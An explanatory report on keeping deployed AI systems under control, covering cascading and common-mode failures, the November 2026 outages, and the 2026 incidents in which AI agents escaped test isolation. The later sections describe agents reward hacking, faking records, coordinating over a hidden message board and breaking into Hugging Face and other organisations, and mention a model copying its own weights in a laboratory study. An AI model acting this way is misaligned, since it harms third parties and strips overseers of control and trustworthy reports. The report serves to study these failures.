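# Controlling AI systems deployed across networks, and preventing their misuse by governments and individuals

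## What does it mean to control an AI system after it has been deployed?

An AI system is deployed when it starts doing real work, inside the company that developed it or for customers elsewhere. Before then, only the developer has the system and can retrain or delete it. After deployment, the system may run on computers with several owners, and it may send messages, move money and change files that belong to other people. Control after deployment means people's power over the system in those conditions. This control can fail when the system does harm that nobody intended. A person or government can also have full control of a well-functioning system and use it to do harm on purpose.

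*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all worried about losing control of AI in the early days of computing. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which surveys the research, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers.

### The parts of an AI agent

A furniture wholesaler might hand its email and supplier payments to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an email account. The agent would read incoming mail, check each invoice against the order, pay it and reply to the supplier.

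The agent is built around a trained model, which consists of its weights, a file of learned numbers. Compute is the hardware, chiefly specialised chips, that runs calculations on those numbers. The calculations produce only text. A separate control program reads the text and passes any request it finds, such as "pay invoice 4417", to one of the agent's tools, in this case a connection to the company's bank. The bank's response goes back to the model as new input, and the loop starts again. Permissions determine which requests the bank and the mail server will accept. For example, the agent might be allowed to read mail but not delete it, and to pay up to €2,000 without a signature from the finance office.

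No single machine holds all of this. The weights often sit in a data centre that the developer or a cloud company owns, possibly in another country, where the same model serves many other customers. The control program may run on a rented server. The payments happen on the bank's computers, and the emails end up on the suppliers'. Cutting the power in the wholesaler's office might turn off only a few screens. If the model were open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights, the wholesaler could run the whole agent on its own hardware, but the developer could not recall the weights.

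How much harm an agent could do depends heavily on how it is deployed. Bengio and colleagues single out its permissions, its access (to the internet, cloud computing and tools) and its criticality, meaning the importance of whatever it is connected to, such as a power grid or a financial system. An agent with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to set up new computing resources or copy model weights out that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both use the same model.

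### Directing, limiting, stopping, reversing

The word "control" covers at least four abilities. Directing a system means getting it to pursue a chosen goal, and changing that goal midway if necessary. Limiting it means restricting what it can reach or spend, whatever text the model produces. Stopping it means ending its activity, and reversal means undoing what it has already done. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which ties loss of control to people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". That list omits reversal, which may be the most important ability when the system is a payments agent.

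An operator can easily have one of these kinds of control and lack another. Suppose the agent misreads invoices. The €2,000 cap still limits it, but the wholesaler is failing to direct it, so it pays the wrong bills below the cap. Or suppose it follows every instruction but works through the finance director's login, with all her rights. Then the company directs it well but hardly limits it. Most often, an operator can stop an agent but can't reverse what it has done. Revoking a password may halt the agent within seconds, but the money it sent to a fraudster is gone and its emails are already in other people's inboxes.

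Different parties also hold these abilities. The bank can block payments but not emails. The developer can withdraw the model from every customer at once, but does not know which of the wholesaler's payments were wrong. The wholesaler does know, and can stop using the model itself, but cannot stop other customers from using it.

To stop an AI system in time, people need to understand what it is doing as well as have a way to switch it off. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) is the classic statement of this point. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had also written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. In the 1960 paper, he disputed the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have built. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster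 than people, so people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, when criticism is too late to matter. A machine can therefore escape effective control without being cleverer than its makers. Wiener's evidence was modest, consisting of programs that learned to beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play, but his argument doesn't rely much on it because it depends only on a difference in speed.

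He compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because his body does not report its own position to him. An operator with a working off switch but no timely information is in a similar state: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The wholesaler's staff have the power to stop their agent at any time, but if it pays 300 false invoices overnight, they do not find out until nine in the morning.

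### Misuse, misprogramming and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person, group or government deliberately causes with an AI system. If a clerk tells the wholesaler's agent to pay invoices from a firm that the clerk secretly owns, the agent is working as designed and the clerk controls it completely. Everyone else's control over the clerk has failed, and an off switch doesn't protect them if the clerk controls it. The same is true of a government that uses AI systems against its own citizens.

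Misprogramming is a fault in a system's goal, instructions, training or permissions that causes harm nobody intended. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The fault there is in the goal, but it can also be in the training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to the coin and going to the spot had looked identical throughout training, so the agent's good behaviour there was no evidence that it had learned to seek the coin. Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend.

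Loss of control is rarer and much more disputed. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that obeys a thief doesn't meet this definition, because it is still under somebody's control. The first edition of their report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that wording. The newer definition also covers cases where there is a clear way to regain control but using it would be ruinous, such as switching off a large share of the world's data centres.

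The agent that overpays for one night and stops in the morning does not meet this definition, but it would if it copied itself to other computers and kept running there after the company, the developer and the police had all failed to shut it down.

For that to happen, according to Bengio and colleagues, a system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Their evidence on copying was mixed. In one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers the code and weights that researchers had presented to it as its own. But models could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Overall, they judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, at levels too low for loss of control. That judgement dates from February 2026,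 before that summer's incidents. They also report that experts disagree widely about the future. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour.

Misuse, misprogramming and loss of control can overlap. Overly broad permissions are a programming fault, and they let the clerk's fraud reach every account the company has. People may also cause a loss of control deliberately. Bengio and colleagues mention malice, a belief that AI systems should be under less human control, and emotional attachment to them as possible motives, though they say it is very uncertain how common these are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists the deliberate release of highly agentic systems as a route to loss of control. All three problems would occur together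 if a criminal released a self-copying agent to collect money, made a mistake in its instructions, and then found that his command to quit no longer reached the copies.

### Martin Rees's argument

Martin Rees, a British cosmologist and co-founder of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has argued since the 2010s that connection makes faults and abuses of new technology a worldwide danger. Put as premises, the argument runs:

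1. Societies depend on connected networks, such as electricity grids, air traffic control, international finance and supply chains, and a breakdown of these would be catastrophic.
2. A few people, or a single fault, can therefore cause harm across the world.
3. Nobody can enforce rules against this worldwide, any more than anyone can enforce drug laws or tax laws worldwide.

He concludes that rules will not prevent all such harm. He has said several times that "whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere."

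The enforcement premise began as a claim about biotechnology, not AI. In *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, Rees (2015) compared a network breakdown with the financial crisis of 2008 and then turned to biotechnology. He wrote that it is hard to make a hydrogen bomb in secret, whereas biotechnology needs only small equipment that also has innocent uses. Biologists had once agreed guidelines for DNA research among themselves, but their field had since become far more international and commercial. *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, based on a lecture Rees gave at the University of Bath in 2017, makes the same case in nearly the same words, and the comparison with drug and tax laws again concerns rules for biotechnology. Later in that text, he turns to AI, but notes only that some specialists already want guidelines and others think the concern premature.

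Rees widened the claim in later interviews. Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future* lists AI with biotechnology and cyber technology among the things that a small group could misuse "by error or by design", and in it Rees calls the rules for all of them harder to enforce globally than drug or tax laws. He told Tucker (2019), in *Observer*, that this is because cyber and biotechnology do not need the conspicuous special-purpose facilities that let inspectors monitor nuclear work. In the House of Lords session recorded as *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), he said that AI companies could move between jurisdictions to evade regulation, just as they do to evade fair taxation.

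That differs from the reason he gave in 2019. A small laboratory escapes the rules because nobody can find it, whereas a multinational company is easy to find but escapes them by moving. AI may pose both problems, but the largest AI systems need conspicuous data centres, so the argument from biotechnology does not apply to them without changes.

Rees doubts that AI will take over. He signed the May 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but later explained that a super-intelligent takeover worried him less than other dangers (Durrani, 2023, *Regulating AI will slow the pace of science*). The danger he named in the Lords was dependence on interconnected networks whose failure could cause breakdowns "that cascade globally". He told the podcast Keen On America that society could collapse within "two or three days" of such a failure. He told Andriotakis in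 the Greek interview *Μάρτιν Ρις* that the singularity, the idea of runaway machine intelligence, was pure science fiction, and that the greatest immediate risk was over-dependence on global networks that AI controls. His doubt seems to concern the coming decades, since in the 2015 text he thought it likely that machines would eventually gain dominance on Earth.

Rees's fear is close to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so broadly that they gradually lose control. Bengio and colleagues mostly set this aside to examine the active kind, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it. A reader can therefore accept all of Rees's premises and still think an AI takeover is absurd. For the same reason, laboratory evidence that models deceive their testers does little to confirm or refute his view.

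Two steps in the argument look weak. People evade drug and tax laws, but those laws still prevent many violations, and his own nuclear example shows that some rules do work across borders. The comparison supports only the milder conclusion he gave Tucker, that "we can't eliminate these threats completely". The argument also assumes, without stating it, that nobody interrupts the harm before it has spread. Wiener supplied this assumption in 1960, when he warned against starting machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene. He wrote that the owners of such a machine had better be quite sure that they gave it the purpose they really wanted.

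The claim about dependence on networks (premise 1) depends on why connection makes a mistake or an abuse worse, above all through cascades, in which each failed system makes others fail. Some evidence on whether one fault or a few people can do worldwide harm (premise 2) comes from 2026, when AI agents reached outside systems. The answer also depends on what individuals, small groups and governments could deliberately do with AI. Wiener's assumption is false wherever people can switch off a running system in time or contain one that has spread across the internet. It also depends on whether people keep meaningful human control, meaning enough understanding, time and authority to change what a system does. The claim that nobody can enforce the rules worldwide (premise 3) depends on what national laws require, who may order a shutdown, how far those laws reach across borders, and what international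 agreements could add.

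## Why does connection make a mistake or an abuse worse?

When the wholesaler's agent misreads an invoice, the wholesaler loses some money. The same misreading costs far more if thousands of firms use the same model, if the agent acts faster than anyone checks, or if the suppliers' systems act on its messages. Connection can multiply the harm even if the agent is no more capable and the mistake is no worse. This was happening long before AI agents existed.

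The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He sorted systems by two properties, tight coupling and interactive complexity. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last quickly and in a fixed order, and operators can't easily pause it or substitute something else. An interactively complex system has parts that affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot quickly understand. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Universities are complex, but a muddle in one department seldom harms another because they are loosely coupled. Nuclear plants have both properties. Perrow argued that in such systems some combination of small failures will eventually defeat the safeguards, however careful the staff, and he called the resulting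 accidents "normal" because he considered them inevitable, even if rare.

Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley pointed out that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have both of Perrow's properties but very few accidents. The properties are also hard to measure, so Perrow's theory does not predict how often a given system will fail. The theory does explain why connection matters, since connecting two systems tends to remove the delay between them and create interactions nobody has considered.

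### Many copies of one model

Suppose a thousand organisations each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, ten will fail per year. If their failures are independent, the number will usually be close to ten, and more than 20 will fail in fewer than one year in 500. The chance that all thousand fail in the same year is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose that all thousand organisations depend on one component, and that only a fault in that component can make them fail. The average is still ten failures per year, but in 99 years out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and in the remaining year all thousand fail at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Even if only a tenth of each organisation's risk comes from the shared component, all thousand still fail together about once in a thousand years.

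A thousand simultaneous failures can be much worse than a thousand spread over time. A hospital whose computers fail can send patients to the next hospital, unless the computers there have failed too. There are also too few repair crews to go everywhere at once.

Copies of an AI model share their weights, and therefore their faults. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives this as one reason a local error might have much wider consequences, though its argument is conceptual and does not quantify the risk. Buying models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

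The best-known common-mode failure of recent years began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its software on customers' Windows computers. No AI agent or attacker was involved. The software tried to read 21 values where another part of the program supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. That was under 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Many machines crashed again before they could download a repair, so people had to fix them by hand. On 29 July, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. Computers running Apple's system or Linux kept working because they did not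 have the fault.

### Faster than people can react

The harm a faulty system does is roughly its rate of harmful actions multiplied by the time before somebody stops it. If a clerk processes ten invoices an hour and a supervisor checks the work hourly, at most ten bad payments go out between checks. An agent that processes a thousand invoices an hour could send out a thousand bad payments in the same time. To keep the maximum at ten, the supervisor would have to check every 36 seconds.

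On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in the "flash crash". According to a report published that September by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment company had started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. That raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one stretch of 14 seconds, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

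The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, to about 9% below its opening level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price of the contracts began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Economists still dispute how much the selling program contributed. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he never meant to execute. The programs followed simple rules, but investigators needed almost five months to explain what had happened in a few minutes, which fits Wiener's 1960 warning about fast machines.

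### Failures that cause more failures

A cascade passes from one system to the next, unlike a common-mode failure. How far it spreads depends on R, the average number of further failures each failure causes.

If R is 0.8, one initial failure causes 0.8 more on average, and those cause another 0.64. The total, including the first failure, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If R is 1.5, each step adds more failures than the one before. The tenth step adds 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, for a total of about 171. The thirtieth would add about 192,000.

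These figures assume that R stays the same at every step, that nobody repairs anything, that no system fails twice, and that the network is unlimited. Real networks are finite, so growth slows as fewer working systems remain. The figures are also averages, and a cascade may stop by chance even when R is 1.5. If chance variation follows a Poisson distribution, a standard assumption, about 42% of cascades do.

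More connections raise R. Suppose ten systems depend on one system, and each has an 8% chance of failing when that system fails. Then R is 0.8, and a cascade ends after about five failures. With ten more dependents of the same kind, R becomes 1.6, and a cascade can spread through the whole network even though no part has become less reliable.

An early example is the Morris worm, a program that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released on 2 November 1988. It copied itself between computers through flaws in widely used network software. Morris apparently meant it to spread without being noticed. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, until the copies made machines unusable. The usual rough estimate is that it affected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet at the time. Programmers at several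 universities analyzed the worm and circulated repairs within about a day, and most sites recovered within days. A federal appeals court later put the cost of dealing with it at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. Morris released the worm deliberately but misjudged how fast it would copy itself, so an abuse and a programming mistake made each other worse.

AI agents can pass on corrupted messages in a similar way. Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated up to a million agents that ran the same model and talked in random pairs. One doctored image placed in one agent's memory reached nearly every agent within about 30 rounds. Even if the number of affected agents had doubled every round, reaching a million would have taken 20 rounds. The simulation had no defenders and no variety of models, so it shows how fast such an image could spread under favourable conditions, not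 how likely that is to happen.

### Permissions that reach many places

If the wholesaler's agent holds logins for the bank, the warehouse and forty suppliers' ordering systems, one bad instruction can do damage in all of those places without a failure having to spread from one to another.

A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form, as text, and does not reliably tell them apart. Someone who wants to abuse an agent may therefore be able to use its permissions, which nobody gave him, by getting text in front of it. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy called this kind of problem the "confused deputy", in which a program with wide authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Limits on an agent's permissions help only while they hold, and OpenAI's agents went beyond theirs when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

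Ordinary software offers examples of both abuse and error. Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that attackers inserted malicious code into Optimizely, a tool that 178 organisations, including CNN and the BBC, use to test versions of their web pages. The attackers didn't need to break into each organisation, because all of them had already given Optimizely access to their pages. Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* describes an error at Workday, which runs personnel software for about 11,500 organisations. Workday was testing its backup site in November 2026 when the site unexpectedly connected to live customer databases. Workday shut customers out while it checked the data, which would not have been necessary if the test site had had no means of reaching live data.

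The obvious remedy is to give each agent only the permissions its task requires. This is an old rule in computer security, but people often break it because much of an agent's value comes from its access. The wholesaler, for example, bought an agent so that nobody would have to carry information between the mail, the warehouse and the bank.

### Agents that are harmless alone

AI agents can do harm in combination even when none of them is broken and nobody is dishonest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, surveys such cases. It distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate against the interests of people. It also lists seven risk factors, including network effects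 and feedback loops that destabilise a whole system.

In one experiment on miscoordination, researchers trained language models on different countries' driving conventions and then had them respond to an approaching emergency vehicle. Each model had a sensible rule for making way, so testing either one alone would have revealed no problem. But the rules clashed, and the cars often failed to clear the road.

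The best evidence on collusion comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied places with exactly two competing stations. Profit margins did not change when one station adopted pricing software, but rose by about 28% when both did. The finding is less direct than it sounds, because the economists had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Still, it fits programs learning not to undercut one another, which would not require a human conspiracy.

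*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* points out that layered control systems can create risk "even when every component is behaving exactly as intended", but it leaves systems with several AI agents to later work. Testing how agents interact is difficult because a thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs, not counting groups of three or the different orders in which they can act. Most of the real-world evidence comes from simple trading and pricing programs, and much of the evidence about language-model agents comes from simulations.

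### The American outages of November 2026

In one week of November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email, American air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, and an internal network of the National Security Agency. Many people suspected a cyberattack or runaway AI. The two largest failures have detailed explanations that don't involve AI.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the email failure to a defect that a July software change introduced into the gateway servers that direct traffic to its Exchange Online service. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and older hardware. On 12 November, three ordinary conditions coincided: about 14% of capacity was offline, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American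 use was at its daily peak. As servers froze, the system automatically sent their traffic to those still working, which then froze too, until more than 80% were unresponsive.

Each failure in this kind of cascade makes the next more likely, so a constant R doesn't describe it. If total traffic stays the same and the remaining servers share it equally, losing 14% of the servers raises the load on each of the others by 16%, and losing 80% multiplies it by five. Barriers between groups of servers should have stopped the spread, but IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* describes how a separate problem kept them from working.

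The main disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). People in more than 70 countries reported problems. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations, that some staff went back to paper records, and that one consultancy put the losses at about $7 billion. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages.

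On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States from mid-afternoon until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. The trouble affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the agency cautioned that the halt did not directly cause all of them. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had been installing a router, a device that directs network traffic, at a radio site in Arkansas and did not know that the fibre-optic line he was connecting to had a fault. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that the technician "ultimately forced it through" (FedScoop, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). This sent a flood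 of signals into the network over a backup copper line.

The accident fits the pattern Perrow described, including the backup line that carried the problem. Responsibility is still in dispute. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two makes of router, while the maker of the new router says the device worked as the installer had configured it. Bedford's account rests on a preliminary analysis.

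The day after the halt, Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", and Microsoft also ruled out AI agents, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Both organisations have an interest in the answer, and Microsoft sells AI products, but each has described a specific chain of events that would produce the failure without AI. The claim that AI was responsible has much less support. In an interview covered by Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026), Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated the opinion of an unnamed person in the technology industry that self-repairing code had overrun older systems, but he also called the incidents unrelated.

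T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in so short a time suggested a shared cause. That would be a common-mode failure, and it was reasonable to look for one. But the article doesn't give the number of large outages in an ordinary week, and the causes found for Microsoft and the FAA have no component in common. Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI plays a less direct role by finding software flaws so quickly that organisations must rush out repairs, which strains old systems. This doesn't fit the FAA's case, where the contractor was replacing copper lines. It could fit Microsoft's, since the defect arrived in a fix, but no published account connects that fix with AI. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency have each given only a brief explanation, so the lack of evidence means less in their cases.

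### Connection as a remedy

The strongest objection to this argument is that connection also lets people monitor systems remotely, repair them quickly and shut them down centrally. If a thousand organisations share one system, a single good team can find and fix a flaw for all of them, whereas with separate systems each organisation would need its own team to do the same work.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, sharing a well-maintained component cuts each organisation's yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%. The average falls from ten failures a year to one, but all thousand organisations now fail together, once in a thousand years. Sharing is then better unless a failure does more than ten times as much harm when everyone else has failed too. The harm probably doesn't grow that much for a payroll system, but it might for hospitals or power grids.

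A system spread over many places can also be quite easy to control. The FAA's network links thousands of sites, but it stabilised once L3Harris blocked two of them. The FAA then switched off the suspect function on more than 60 other routers. In 2010 a five-second pause at one exchange interrupted the fall in futures prices. Whether people can stop a distributed system depends less on how many machines it has than on whether somebody has authority over the important ones and can still reach them.

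In several of these cases, the affected systems were hard to reach. The machines that CrowdStrike's update had crashed could not receive the correction. Microsoft's restarted servers froze again under a backlog of traffic, so engineers had to take them out of service in groups, repair them and restore traffic gradually. In 1988 a friend of Morris sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late to help. Monitoring can also fail. It took hours to identify the Arkansas site, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, and a review by Cisco, which made the overwhelmed routers, found that L3Harris had prolonged the disruption by being slow to detect the instability.

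Perrow argued that central control is difficult in a system that is both tightly coupled and complex, because the two properties require conflicting arrangements. Tight coupling leaves no time to argue, so everyone has to obey orders from the centre at once. But when the system is also complex, nobody at the centre understands what is going on, so people on the spot need the freedom to investigate. A quick order to shut everything down may be wrong, for instance if hospitals depend on what it turns off.

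The reply therefore refutes the claim that connected systems are uncontrollable, but not the claim that connection makes the worst cases worse. Every failure described here ended within a few weeks, and some ended within minutes. None came close to the social collapse that Martin Rees fears, but they don't show whether it could happen, because electricity, water and most communications kept working. Apart from Morris's worm, the faulty software also had owners who could work on it, and it did not copy itself elsewhere while they did.

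Engineers can keep much of the benefit of connection while limiting the damage. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to divide its gateways into smaller zones so that a failure stays in one of them. CrowdStrike now releases updates in stages, so a faulty one should crash a few machines instead of millions. However, this means most customers receive each protection later, and that delay is becoming more dangerous. In November 2026, Google warned that attackers were using AI to examine software updates, identify the flaw each one repairs, and build an attack on it without human involvement.

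## What happened when AI agents reached outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being told to attack it. OpenAI described the breach in a technical report on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its own investigation the same day, with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening, where the three investigators say they spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their text, but they say they point out any redactions important to their conclusions.

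### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a flaw in software and build a working attack that exploits it. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and relied on isolation instead. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. Most of the later activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. A smaller share came from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

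The trouble began on 8 May, two months before the breach, when an agent in a training run tried and failed to get out of its environment to fetch files it needed for a spreadsheet task. Four days later, another agent with a similar problem left a note in an internal service that many agents shared, asking whether any of them had the missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

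On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), California's attorney general later alleged that OpenAI had assumed the activity was part of the test. That would be an easy mistake, since agents meant to practise attacks will set off the same alarms as agents carrying out real ones.

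On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained administrator rights over it, so the investigators took it offline and repaired the flaws they knew about. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the message board meant, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

A day later, agents were on the internet again and had built a new message board. About 1,200 agents used it between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The summary of METR's findings in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them joined the attack. At least one agent recognised another's activity as malicious and declined to take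 part.

The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. In less than 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. By the end of 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken internal passwords and keys as well as parts of private datasets. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service. California's complaint alleges that the agents took 17,600 actions against the company and that repairs occupied its security team for two weeks.

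### Who noticed, and how it stopped

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and cut off access on 13 July. It disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

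OpenAI's next alarm came from inside its own systems on 19 July, after agents had gained administrator control of part of its cloud infrastructure. Some of these agents ran a different unreleased model and had got in with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, so the two companies were likely investigating the same incident. Press accounts date OpenAI's discovery to either 19 July, when the alarm came, or 20 July, when investigators found this link. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

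OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to link those commands to its own agents. Stopping the agents was much quicker. On 20 July responders halted ExploitGym, disabled 311 file stores the agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and cut the test environment off from outside networks. By 23 July OpenAI thought it had shut down everything that ran this family of research models, but on 29 July it found one more version running.

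### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's explanation is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were over 40 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

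Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. OpenAI found that one agent, asked to recreate a hidden software library, had broken into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It received the reward anyway, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed forbidden infrastructure more and more often. By this report's definitions, this was misprogramming, with faults in the training, the tasks and the permissions.

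METR and OpenAI give slightly different motives for the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. According to noze, METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how that program worked, whereas OpenAI's report says they were looking for solutions to copy. In both accounts the agents wanted a better score, and the damage to Hugging Face was incidental. But if METR is right, keeping the answers off Hugging Face would not have removed the main reason to attack it.

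The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked records. OpenAI acknowledges attempts to tamper with records but says that none changed the logs its graders and monitors see, and that nearly all were aimed at automatic graders rather than people. Outside this test, too, an operator who relies on an agent's own account of its work may not notice that anything is wrong.

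OpenAI later tested how much its usual safeguards would have helped. It found that the instructions and controls in its commercial products could reduce the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary and has an obvious interest in the result, but removing the safeguards plausibly made a large difference.

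### Other companies' models

Anthropic disclosed four breaches between July and September 2026. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* explains that Anthropic mistakenly connected its models to the internet during security tests. Opus 4.7 was meant to attack a fictional company but reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 got into an outside system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed. An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before stopping, and Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, dates the earliest of the first three disclosed breaches to April.

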